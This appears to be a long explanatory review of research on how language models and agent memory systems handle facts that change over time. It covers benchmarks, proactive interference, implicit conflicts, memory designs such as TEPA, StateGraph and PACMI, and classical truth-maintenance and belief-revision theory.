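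Most of the gain came from making the list. At 262,000 tokens, the score was 82 percent whether a program or the model picked the newest entry. So the model could apply the rule "the newest wins" once it had a list of candidates, but it was much less reliable when it had to find them, compare them and answer in one step. The direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling, which may explain part of the difference.

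An older benchmark avoids the problem of world knowledge by asking about an invented user. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about long chat histories, including some about facts that changed ("knowledge updates"). The user mentions facts in passing and might, for instance, ask for help with car insurance after buying a car instead of announcing the purchase. The standard histories are about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens long, and Wu and colleagues chose the unrelated conversations so that they would rarely conflict with the facts being tested.

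This makes LongMemEval more realistic than FactConsolidation but less demanding in one respect, because few outdated statements compete with the current one. The length of the history still had a large effect on 2024 models. GPT-4o answered 87 percent of questions correctly when it saw only the relevant conversations, and 61 percent when it had to read the whole 115,000-token history. These scores cover all questions, not just those about updated facts. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems range from 68 to 85 percent, depending on the provider, model and benchmark version.

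The two-step method did not improve accuracy in this setting. On 45 knowledge-update questions, Reddy and Challaram got 26 correct answers with the method and 29 by asking GPT-4o-mini directly, a difference that could be due to chance. Their method depends on finding matching statements with clear version markers, and casual remarks in a chat are harder to match than numbered facts.

### Hundreds of old versions

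Psychologists call it "proactive interference" when earlier learning makes newer information harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard memory experiment to test language models for it. The model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer". The entries cover 46 categories, with 3 to 400 values each, in mixed order. The model then has to give the latest value for every category.

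Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. At moderate levels of interference, the wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category. World knowledge can't explain these errors, since "Pollock" is no more correct as a value for "visual art" than the one that replaced it. Old versions can therefore mislead a model even when it has no prior reason to favor them, at least when there are many of them.

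After 100 updates, telling the models to disregard everything earlier about a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the remaining errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant gave them, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it had after 30 to 45 without it. However, this method suits only tests in which none of the old information matters.

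In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the experiment with 39 models and also asked for the first value in each category. Every model was better overall at recalling the first value than the latest. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent with 3 values per category to 3 percent with 300. The figure for 300 may exaggerate the effect of interference, because that stream has 13,800 entries and the smallest context windows tested hold only about 8,000 tokens.

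Models differed widely on a score that combines all levels of difficulty and has a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and the early reasoning model o1 scored 22. Wang and Sun had found that larger models resist interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable link between model size and resistance. Neither study found that a larger context window helps.

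*Learning to Forget* (2026) traces the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Standard attention includes every earlier entry in the computation and doesn't switch off those that later entries have replaced. This is a plausible reason for old values to affect a model's answers. But it can't be a fixed limit on such models, because all the models Chattaraj and Raj tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, use this general design.

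### Old versions or sheer length?

These results seem to conflict with Guo and Guo's finding that longer logs lowered accuracy but that extra updates to the permission in question made no measurable difference. The two experiments differ in several ways that can explain the apparent conflict.

The main experiment by Wang and Sun can't separate the effect of old values from the effect of length, because every additional update also makes the stream longer. They also ran a fixed-length version, but varied the number of categories the model had to report, not the number of old values. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, was almost always right when it reported 2 categories and less than 5 percent right when it reported all 46. This is good evidence that keeping track of many things at once is hard, but it doesn't show how much harm the old values do when the length stays the same.

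Guo and Guo did hold the length constant, but they varied the number of updates over a much narrower range, from 3 to 17. Their model also had to answer only a yes-or-no question about one permission. A model that relies on an outdated entry in such a log will often be right by luck, because many outdated entries match the current state, whereas relying on an outdated value for "visual art" nearly always produces a visible error.

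Their comparison also starts from a log that already contains old versions. In the equal-size experiment, going from no old version to one made Qwen2.5-7B lose more than half its correct answers. The first obsolete entry may cause most of the drop in accuracy, with the next dozen adding little. None of these experiments tests that directly. A test would need to vary the number of old versions from zero upward in a text of fixed length.

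### From answers to actions

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) studies agents that use tools in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user and the agent agree on something in one session, such as the amount of a refund, and change it in a later one. In another session, the agent has to act on the new value, not just report it, and that value is only in its memory. A program then checks whether the agent did the right thing.

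One type of memory searches past sessions for passages similar in meaning to the current task. With this memory, GPT-4.1-mini had the latest value in its context in 55 sessions and used it in 30 of them. The true number of uses may be a little higher, because the automatic check sometimes missed a value that the agent had written in a different format. In the recorded sessions, the search often returned the old and new values together without indicating which was newer, and the agent averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one.

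The same model succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of these tasks when given the full earlier conversations in order. That is much better than small models did on the access log, but the histories here covered only a few sessions, and the latest value was always correct. The order of the conversations seems to provide the information that was missing from the search results.

Rereading the full history is expensive, however. Mishra and Mishra found that in the simplest customer-support tasks, a session with the full history cost 2.7 times as much as one with no memory. They also divided each method's gain in success by its extra cost. By this measure, the best alternative in each field of work was 2.7 to 3.9 times as good as rereading the full history.

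The study also planted outdated records on purpose, at two different rates. One of the memories it tested combined a list of current facts with a search of past sessions. At the higher rate, planted records lowered this memory's success rate by 25 percentage points, the only harm from planted records that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Even without planted records, the combined memory did worse on changed facts than the list alone, because the search brought back old values that the list had already replaced.

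Newer models have the problem too, though apparently to a lesser degree. In a small check on customer-support tasks with changed facts, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75 percent of the time with the search and every time with the full history. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75 percent of the time even with the full history. It quoted the updated refund correctly but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was its own messages repeating what the user had said. The test counts this as a failure, but a company might well prefer it, since the latest value isn't always authorized.

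### When memory does worse than no memory

If old records can mislead an agent, it might sometimes do better with no memory at all. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *TEPA* (2026) with a series of tasks in which the right tool changes partway through without announcement. They compared an "append-only" memory, which keeps every record available, with their own system, TEPA. TEPA files records by topic and stops using a record when recent results contradict it, but keeps a copy for inspection.

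| Test after the reversal | Append-only memory | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Real file operations | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| Changed user preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

In all three tests, the agent would have done better with no memory than with its full memory. The preference figure for TEPA comes from a variant that also tries out a new record before relying on it.

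No language model took part in these three tests. A fixed program made the choices, so that differences in the results would come only from the memory. The tests therefore show how much harm an old record does to a system that acts on it, and don't show how often a model would do so. Zhou and colleagues express the difference in a simple condition. Let *ξ* be the probability that the memory returns an outdated record, *η* the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the benefit of whatever correct information the memory also returns. Keeping everything is worse than having no memory when

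*ξ* × *η* > *b*

The equal-size experiment gives a rough estimate of *η* for real models. The old statement was always in view, and Qwen2.5-7B followed it on 41 of the 74 questions (55 percent), while Qwen3-14B followed it on 12 percent. A model that nearly always picks the current version is likely to do better with a cluttered memory than with none.

Zhou and colleagues tested a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on the 6,000-token version of FactConsolidation. It scored 58 percent with the append-only memory and 89 percent with TEPA. It also scored 89 percent with a much simpler memory that overwrites each fact with the latest version, so TEPA's added complexity made no difference where the updates were explicit. In the simulated tool test, the simpler memory did no better than the append-only one because it recorded only successes, so the old record stayed until the agent happened to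 succeed with a different tool.

TEPA works only if the system can match records about the same thing. In the main tests, fixed rules assigned each record to its topic without error. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20 percent of the topic labels, the success rate after the reversal of the simulated tools fell from 95 to 78 percent.

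## Do models notice when a later event quietly makes an earlier memory invalid?

In most of the experiments so far, a later message stated the new value, so the model could compare two statements about the same thing. But people often mention an event without saying what it changes. Suppose an engineer promises on Tuesday to sign off the release in person the following Monday. On Friday she asks the agent to move her meetings because she will be in Tokyo all next week. Neither message refers to the other, but the agent should stop counting on her promise after the second one.

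In an implicit conflict, a later statement invalidates an earlier one without explicitly negating it or announcing a correction. A reader can find the conflict only by working out what the later statement implies.

### How STALE builds its cases

STALE, a benchmark published in May 2026, tests how well language models handle implicit conflicts in a user's chats with an assistant. It has two types of cases, with 200 of each.

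In a same-attribute conflict, both statements concern the same fact about the user. For example, a user who has been based in Seattle for years later mentions setting up utilities at a new place in Austin. In a propagated conflict, the later statement changes one fact, and by common sense another must change too. For example, a user who loves cycling ten miles to the office later complains that their doctor wants to keep their leg in a cast for at least six more weeks, but never mentions commuting again.

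STALE used language models to write its cases, starting from a list of 104 attributes such as bedtime, debt and means of commuting. One model wrote an everyday remark that established the value of an attribute, and another wrote a later remark that undermined it. Members of the research team then accepted, corrected or rejected each pair. They rejected pairs in which the later remark was too weak to overturn the earlier one or made the change too obvious.

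Models then turned each remark into a short chat in which the user mentions the fact while asking for help with something else. The designers placed these two chats among 48 unrelated ones, mostly taken from LongMemEval, to make a history of about 150,000 tokens. They filtered out unrelated chats that would contradict the remarks or add clues. They also dated the questions so that the change would still apply. In the cycling case, that means before the cast is due to come off.

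### Three questions about a broken leg

The designers ask three separate questions about every history. For the cyclist, they are roughly these:

- **Direct question:** Does the user still cycle to the office? An answer passes if it recognizes that this may no longer be true.
- **Loaded question:** Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which new scenic route could they take tomorrow? An answer passes if it challenges the premise or brings up the injury.
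- **Request for help:** The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow morning and wants to know the best way to get there. An answer passes only if the plan suits someone with a leg in a cast, and a vague answer fails.

The designers call the abilities these questions test state resolution, premise resistance and implicit policy adaptation. None of the questions mentions the cast, so the model has to connect the cast to each question unprompted.

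The table shows the percentage of answers that passed, as of May 2026. The Claude Opus 4.6 score comes from the designers' code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| Model | Overall | Direct: same attribute | Direct: propagated | Loaded: same attribute | Loaded: propagated | Help: same attribute | Help: propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92 | 69 | 30 | 14 | 71 | 55 |
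| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76 | 42 | 4 | 3.5 | 39 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.4 | 41 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.5 |

All of these models except GPT-4o-mini had the complete history in their context windows. GPT-4o-mini's window was too small, so the designers removed some of the unrelated chats and kept the two relevant ones.

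Propagated conflicts were harder for every model in the table, as one would expect, because the model has to link the two facts itself. More surprisingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the outdated premise in 70 percent of the loaded questions, even though it almost always recognized a same-attribute change when asked directly. Most other models nearly always accepted the premise.

Accepting the premise of a loaded question is partly defensible. The question is the newest message in the context, so a model that gives the most weight to the latest message will tend to accept its premise. Someone who asks about Seattle neighborhoods after moving to Austin may also be planning a visit, or may have moved back. But an answer passes if it acknowledges the change at all, so a model could pass by listing some Seattle neighborhoods and adding that it thought the user now lived in Austin.

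The ranking is also odd. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, scored higher overall than Claude Opus 4.6 and twice as high as GPT-5.4, though both are stronger on most other tasks. So STALE doesn't simply measure general ability. The designers acknowledge that the scores also depend on how a model follows instructions and handles long inputs. For the requests for help, the prompt told the model to respond directly to the latest query, and some models may have taken this as a reason not to mention anything else.

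### Recognizing a change without acting on it

Qwen3.5-27B recognized 76 percent of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but its advice took them into account only 39 percent of the time. The gap was wider for CUPMem, a memory system that STALE's designers propose, which scored 91 percent on the direct questions and 32 percent on the requests for help.

In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their own run of the benchmark. A user says they are asleep by 10:30 every night. Much later, the user mentions a new evening shift at a bookstore, with a bus ride home that ends around 12:30 or 1 a.m. The landlord then offers $100 off the rent if the user locks the courtyard gate by hand at exactly 10:15 every night.

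Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, had both remarks in its context. It identified the change in bedtime and declined to guarantee a 10:30 bedtime on work nights. When asked about the landlord's offer, it discussed staying safe when stepping outside at night but did not mention that the user would usually still be out at 10:15.

One reason for this gap is that an answer can rest on an outdated belief without stating it, which leaves no false sentence for a checker to catch. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had gpt-5.5 check draft answers for outdated assumptions about the user. It found the outdated belief in 88 percent of the answers to direct questions and all of the answers to loaded questions, but in only 38 percent of the answers to requests for help. That last figure fell to 13 percent when the model was given examples or asked to reason step by step.

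Sun and He therefore define an answer as dependent on a fact about the user if changing that fact would change the substance of the answer, whether or not the answer mentions it. Their system first lists what has changed about the user, then checks whether the draft answer fits the current value of each changed fact. It relies on a model to judge whether the two are consistent, rather than altering the fact and generating a new answer, so it can miss a dependence.

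The gap sometimes runs in the other direction. In the propagated cases, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 36.5 percent of the requests for help but only 21 percent of the direct questions, and GPT-5.4 also did better on the requests. This is probably because the two kinds of prompt lead the model to different parts of the history. A request for help getting to the office makes an injured leg relevant, so the model can recommend a taxi without recognizing that what it remembers about cycling is out of date. A direct question about cycling leads it to the earlier chat about cycling, which appears to answer the question.

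Averages don't show how often a model answers every question about the same case correctly. Xiong and colleagues also counted the cases in which all three answers passed. With one existing memory design, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B passed 30 percent of the questions about propagated conflicts, but it passed all three questions in only 18 percent of the cases.

### The old and new facts side by side

Some of these errors could come from failing to find the newer chat rather than from failing to see what it implies. To tell these apart, STALE traced what happened inside LightMem, which ran on GPT-4o-mini and scored 17.8 percent overall, the best of the five existing memory systems tested. LightMem stores extracts from each chat and retrieves up to 20 of them for a question.

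| | Direct questions | Loaded questions | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old information ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| Answer failed although new information was retrieved | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

LightMem usually retrieved the new information. For the direct and loaded questions, it tended to rank the old information first, presumably because those questions repeat the wording of the old remark. Requests for help don't repeat that wording, and for them LightMem seldom ranked the old information first. The model still failed 78.6 percent of the requests for which it had the new information, so better ranking alone would not have fixed the problem.

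LightMem's failure starts when it stores the newer chat and looks up the three most similar existing entries. In 60.5 percent of cases, these included the outdated information, so the system had the old and new facts together before anyone asked a question. But it classified only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update, and nearly all of the rest stayed in the store with nothing to mark them as doubtful.

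When asked directly about a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin, the model answered that the user had moved. But when a question assumed the user still lived in Seattle and asked for resources in neighborhoods there, the old Seattle entry ranked first, the best Austin entry ranked tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle. In another case, a user who had once worried about coastal damp later talked about sweeping red grit off stucco and watering agave. LightMem retrieved both memories, but the model still recommended sealing the windows against moisture. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024, and a current one would probably make better use of the same entries.

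STALE also measures attention between parts of the text in two models that read the whole history, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, using neighboring chats as a baseline. Attention from the question to both relevant chats was clearly above the baseline, but attention from the newer chat back to the older one was much weaker and stayed close to the baseline. This would fit a model that doesn't reconcile the two remarks as it reads, and only compares them once a question arrives.

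When the models answered correctly, they tended to put relatively more attention on the newer chat, particularly in their middle layers. These findings are correlations from at most 20 cases per group. The extra attention might help produce the right answer, or both might result from the change being easier to spot in those cases. The researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed.

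### Scores since May

Two later papers report scores for other models, but under different conditions. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 answered from short retrieved excerpts instead of the whole history. In the other, Xiong and colleagues used only the propagated cases and divided the history among five agents, one of which left after the old remark and returned at the end to answer.

| Date | Model | What it read | Cases | Score |
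|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history | All 400 | 55.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Retrieved excerpts | All 400 | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, with checks and repairs | Retrieved excerpts | All 400 | 73.6% |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Retrieved extracts | 200 propagated | 70.3% |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Retrieved extracts | 200 propagated | 28.3% |
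| September 2026 | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Retrieved extracts | 200 propagated | 22.1% |

The graders also differed. A gpt-5.5 judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 its 39.5 percent, while STALE's original judge gave the same model 37.5 percent. The search limited the model more, because it found both the old and the new remark only 58 percent of the time. The score therefore doesn't measure how Claude Sonnet 5 would do with the whole history in context.

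Gemini 3 Flash's result is the most encouraging. On the same propagated cases in May, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 percent when given the whole history. Gemini 3 Flash also passed both the direct and the loaded question in 64 percent of cases, although almost every model had failed on loaded questions in the original test. The shorter material, the different judge and the new procedure could each explain some of the difference, but the result at least suggests that these models don't inevitably accept an outdated premise.

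The results for Claude Sonnet 5 support the same conclusion. Before the version that reached 73.6 percent, Sun and He built one in which Claude Sonnet 5 checked its own drafts for outdated assumptions and rewrote them where necessary. That alone raised the score from 39.5 to 68.6 percent. So the model could often work out that something had changed, but it did so only when told to check. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, which may well check without being told.

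### Is the old belief really false?

STALE uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade the answers. People also graded 240 of them and agreed with Gemini on 95.8 percent. In eight of the ten disagreements, Gemini rejected an answer that people accepted, and seven of those eight answers were to requests for help. People accepted 42 of the 80 answers to such requests, while Gemini accepted 35. The published scores for acting on a change are therefore probably a little too low, and the gap between recognizing a change and acting on it is probably a little smaller than reported.

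Someone with a broken leg would normally mention it repeatedly, but the designers removed later chats that followed up on the change. This makes the task harder than in real life, because only one remark among 50 chats reveals the change. In other ways the task is easier, because each generated history contains just one conflict, whereas real users change several things at once, change them back, or drift from one habit to another without any single event marking the change.

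A more basic objection is that the later remark often makes the old belief doubtful without making it false. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (October 2026) relabels 179 of STALE's pairs by whether a memory system would be justified in deleting the old claim. Deletion is justified in only 72 of them, and in most of the others the system should ask the user to confirm.

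For the propagated conflicts, only 13 of 90 pairs qualify. This is partly because the labeling rule requires both remarks to concern the same attribute, and propagated conflicts by design do not. But that doesn't explain why 30 of the 89 same-attribute pairs also fail to qualify. The objection matters little for the direct questions, since an answer passes if it admits that the old belief may no longer hold. It matters more for anyone who would use STALE's labels to teach a memory system what to delete.

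Even the broken leg may only temporarily invalidate the memory that the user cycles to work. The cast rules out cycling for now, but the user may start again in two months, and an assistant that had deleted the memory would have to relearn it. As with the urgent fix that briefly suspended the database freeze, the assistant needs to keep both items and know which one applies today.

Some conflicts can't be settled from the stored memories. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (August 2026), a benchmark, collects 541 of them. In some, the right value depends on context that the question leaves out. In others, the user repeatedly takes up and drops a habit, or sources contradict each other. If a user has started and abandoned the same exercise routine three times, it's hard to tell from a remark about a lazy weekend whether the routine is over. STALE's clean before-and-after pairs leave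 out such cases, and therefore the situations in which the best response is to ask the user.

STALE also includes only cases in which something has changed, so a model could get a perfect score on the direct questions by always saying that the information might be out of date. Such a model would be frustrating to use because it would also question valid information. Sun and He tested for this error with separate material. The earlier version of their checker caught 97.5 percent of real changes, but it also treated valid information as outdated in 5 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the kind of case. The later version caught fewer real changes, 87.5 percent, but kept these false alarms to 5 percent or less.

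Even so, the later version rewrote 80 percent of the answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly to add a question asking the user for confirmation. Between 56 and 94 percent of these questions were unnecessary, depending on which model judged them. When Sun and He allowed the system to correct outdated assumptions but not to add questions, it rewrote only 3 percent of such answers, and its score on STALE fell from 73.6 to 72.3 percent.

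## When one fact changes, which conclusions and plans should fall with it?

A conclusion can stop applying even when nothing in the record contradicts it. Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday that she is free on Friday afternoon. The agent concludes that a review at 3 p.m. is feasible and prepares a calendar invitation. On Wednesday she mentions that she has a flight on Friday afternoon. The flight contradicts only her statement that she was free, but the conclusion depended on that statement and the invitation depended on the conclusion, so the agent should discard all three. An agent that checked only the invitation would find nothing wrong with it.

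The example comes from *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents StateGraph, a memory system that follows such chains. STALE's propagated conflicts, such as the broken leg that rules out cycling to work, have one such link, while StateGraph's tests include chains of three or more. The theory behind such chains goes back to the 1970s and shows what an agent would need to know.

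### Storing the reason for each belief

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system, a program that keeps track of why a larger reasoning program believes what it does. As Doyle explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), each stored reason has three parts, written (*I*, *O*, *c*). The system must hold the belief *c* whenever it holds everything in the list *I* and nothing in the list *O*. The agent's reasons for sending the invitation might look like this:

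| Beliefs it must hold (*I*) | Beliefs it must not hold (*O*) | Resulting belief (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| – | The user has plans for Friday afternoon | The user is free on Friday afternoon |
| The user is free on Friday afternoon | – | The 3 p.m. review is feasible |
| The 3 p.m. review is feasible | – | The invitation should go out |

Once the agent records the flight as a plan for Friday afternoon, the first reason no longer holds, so the system drops the belief that the user is free. That belief was the only support for the second, so the system drops the second and then the third, without having to compare the flight with the invitation.

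A belief supported by several reasons stands as long as at least one of them holds, provided that reason doesn't depend on the belief itself. For example, the invitation assumes that the review is feasible, so it can't also be evidence that the review is feasible.

Doyle's system has no access to what the beliefs mean, so the reasoning program that uses it has to supply a reason with every inference and identify which beliefs amount to a contradiction.

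It also marks each belief as either "in" or "out", so it can work with only one set of beliefs at a time. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. Suppose the review is feasible either because the user is free (assumption A) or because a colleague can stand in for her (assumption B). The belief that the review is feasible is then labeled {A}, {B}. If A is given up, {B} remains in the label, so the review is still feasible and the program doesn't have to retrace the argument. If two assumptions turn out to be incompatible, only beliefs that need both of them lose their support. De Kleer's system still takes its reasons from the reasoning program, and it also needs the assumptions to be identified.

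### Ranking beliefs instead

AGM, the best-known theory of belief revision, works without stored reasons for beliefs. It is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It starts with a set of beliefs that includes everything they imply. To give up one belief, you find the largest subsets that don't imply it, select one or more of them, and keep only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

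Suppose an agent believes that the review is on Friday and that the user can attend, then learns that these can't both be true. Logic alone doesn't settle which belief to keep, so the agent also needs a way to choose. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment" and giving up the least valuable ones first.

This ranking has to contain the information that Doyle's system records as reasons. Doyle discusses an example in which someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, and therefore that Oscar is wearing his hat. Under AGM, when they give up the belief about the rain, they also give up the belief about the hat if "Oscar is wearing his hat only if it is raining" ranks above "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat". If the ranking is reversed, they keep the belief about the hat.

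A list of current beliefs is therefore not enough to work out the effects of a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party is against it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favor, but Bob now expects her not to. An agent can't tell Abe's situation from Bob's if its memory store keeps only conclusions, or if a compaction summary keeps its decisions and leaves out the reasons.

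The same entry distinguishes learning more about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. You can conclude that there is no magazine if someone tells you that it's a book, but not if they tell you that they have just put a book there. Similarly, if a user said on Monday that she was free on Friday afternoon but has a flight then, an agent may need to know whether she booked it on Wednesday or had forgotten about it on Monday. Her statement was true when she made it in the first case, but not in the second.

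Gärdenfors argued that keeping track of reasons takes far more work than it is worth, because the justification for a belief seldom goes away. He and the philosopher Gilbert Harman also pointed to experiments in which people rarely remembered their reasons and often kept beliefs after losing all the original evidence for them. Doyle replied that a useful program doesn't have to reason as people do, and that a ranking detailed enough to replace the reasons would probably take at least as much work to keep up to date. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved the two approaches mathematically equivalent.

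In practice, the choice depends largely on which input is easier to get. For a language-model agent, reasons seem easier to get than a ranking of beliefs. A user might well write "I'm free on Friday, so let's do the review then", but hardly anyone ranks their beliefs by how reluctant they would be to give them up.

### Recovering the reasons from a conversation

Even so, users often leave their reasons unstated, and an agent may not record its own. StateGraph uses a language model to reconstruct them. It stores what the agent has observed, the beliefs and plans that followed, and any pending actions. Each belief or plan has one of five statuses:

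- **Current:** the agent may state it as fact.
- **Stale:** it no longer has enough support.
- **Uncertain:** it may or may not still hold, so the agent should flag it.
- **Historical:** it was right at an earlier time and can still answer questions about that time.
- **Needs recompute:** its inputs have changed, so the agent has to work it out again.

When a new message arrives, StateGraph first revises any items the message directly contradicts. It then looks for pairs of items that might depend on each other, using clues such as a shared task or time window, a tool call that used one item to produce the other, and phrases like "because" or "so we can". These clues only suggest candidates, since two notes about the same meeting may not depend on each other. A meeting can also depend on a flight even if the notes about them share no words.

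For each candidate, the model judges whether the second item would still hold if the first no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same. If the second item would fail, the link is strict. The link is weak if the first item contributes but the second would only become doubtful, or already has enough support from elsewhere. If the second item would be unaffected, there is no link.

StateGraph uses these grades when the first item later fails:

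| Link | Other support for the second item | Result for the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | Stale or needs recompute |
| Strict | Survives | Stays current, resting on the other support |
| Weak | None | Uncertain, or carries less weight |
| Weak | Survives | Stays current |
| None | Not checked | No change |

A change spreads further along the chain only through strict links. When a pending action loses its premise, it goes back to the agent for a new plan.

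In the Friday example, the review can happen only if the user is free. The flight makes the record of her availability stale. Nothing else supports the conclusion that the review can happen, so StateGraph holds back the invitation.

Now suppose that on Tuesday the user had arranged for a colleague to run the review if she couldn't. The record of her availability is still stale, but the review remains feasible and the invitation can go out, preferably with the colleague added. The review survives no matter when StateGraph graded the link between her availability and the review. If it graded the link on Monday, it graded it as strict, and the colleague counts as surviving support. If it graded the link after the arrangement, it graded it as weak.

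However, the second reason has to be independent of the first. If the team calendar shows the user as free only because the agent copied her Monday message into it, the calendar entry isn't a separate reason to keep the review.

Agents can also record their reasons as they work instead of reconstructing them later. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents link their conclusions to the observations behind them. When a check failed or the agent reopened finished work, a program could put the old observations back into the context window. With a DeepSeek model, agents solved 86.9 percent of 150 software-repair tasks this way, compared with 80.0 percent when the program didn't bring back the evidence behind finished work. The program only returns the evidence, though, and the model still has to decide which conclusions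 to abandon.

### Fifty test cases

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases they wrote. A case's depth is the number of links from the contradicted item to the last item that should be marked stale as a result. In one case of depth 3, a parcel is addressed to 12 Elm Street. The courier label uses that address, a Thursday delivery estimate uses the label's route, and an email telling Lena about the delivery is waiting to go out. Then a message changes the address to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph correctly marked the label, the estimate and the email as stale, blocked the email, and left a note about a gift message unchanged.

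The main score, F1, counts only the items further along the chain:

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *w* + *m*)

Here *h* is the number of items the system correctly invalidates, *w* the number it incorrectly invalidates and *m* the number it misses. The table gives F1 as a percentage. Every system ran on DeepSeek-v4-Flash with reasoning off.

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more | Tokens per case |
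|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 12,500 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 90,600 |
| CUPMem, also following links | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 104,000 |
| Whole history in context | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 6,000 |

StateGraph outscores CUPMem, the memory system from STALE's designers, by 6.9 points at depth 1 and by 26.0 points at depth 3 or more. Wang and colleagues used their own reimplementation of CUPMem, which needed about seven times as many tokens as StateGraph.

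The last row matters most for long context windows. With these short histories, a case took only about 6,000 tokens in total, so length can't have been much of an obstacle, yet the model still missed about a third of the items that no longer applied. Reasoning might have helped, since models use it for tasks like following a chain of consequences.

Following links matters mostly in longer chains. Without that step, StateGraph scored 71.2 at depth 1 but only 17.9 at depth 3 or more. This may be why it did no better than CUPMem on STALE itself, where the two scored 52.0 and 51.7 percent.

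StateGraph's weak point is finding the links. Its candidate search found only 62.5 percent of the true links, and its final set of links had an F1 of 61.7. The scores for invalidated items can be higher because a missed link does no harm when the item it leads to should survive anyway. The same model proposes the links, grades them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps.

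The results are preliminary. The deepest group has only ten cases, with about 30 items to invalidate in total, and Wang and colleagues tested one model and ran no significance tests. They have no record of how many times they ran each system or how many cases two people labeled. On the cases that two people labeled, agreement (1 is perfect) was 0.79 for status but only 0.56 for the type of dependency. They also left out their results on pending actions because of the missing records. The parcel case is encouraging, but there is no overall figure for how often StateGraph would stop an invitation like the one for Friday.

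### When the links are already known

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, which doesn't have to search for links because the test data supply them, much as the reasoning program did for Doyle's system. PACMI gives each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. The type of link determines how a change spreads. In a hotel-booking example, a remembered fact supports a claim that the agent has used in a decision. When the agent learns that Hotel X is sold out on January 10, the old fact becomes superseded, the claim needs verification and the decision becomes historical only. A similar memory that doesn't depend on the old fact stays active.

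PACMI keeps the text of every memory and uses each memory's state to rank search results. A superseded memory ranks lower for questions about the present and higher for questions about the past. PACMI also checks separately for questions that assume an outdated fact is still true.

On 100 cases with three questions each, PACMI made 3 errors and the strongest alternative made 29. All of the difference came from questions with an outdated premise. Without the premise check, PACMI got 50 of those 100 questions wrong instead of 3, so the check clearly helped. The evidence that following links helps is weaker. Without that step, total errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

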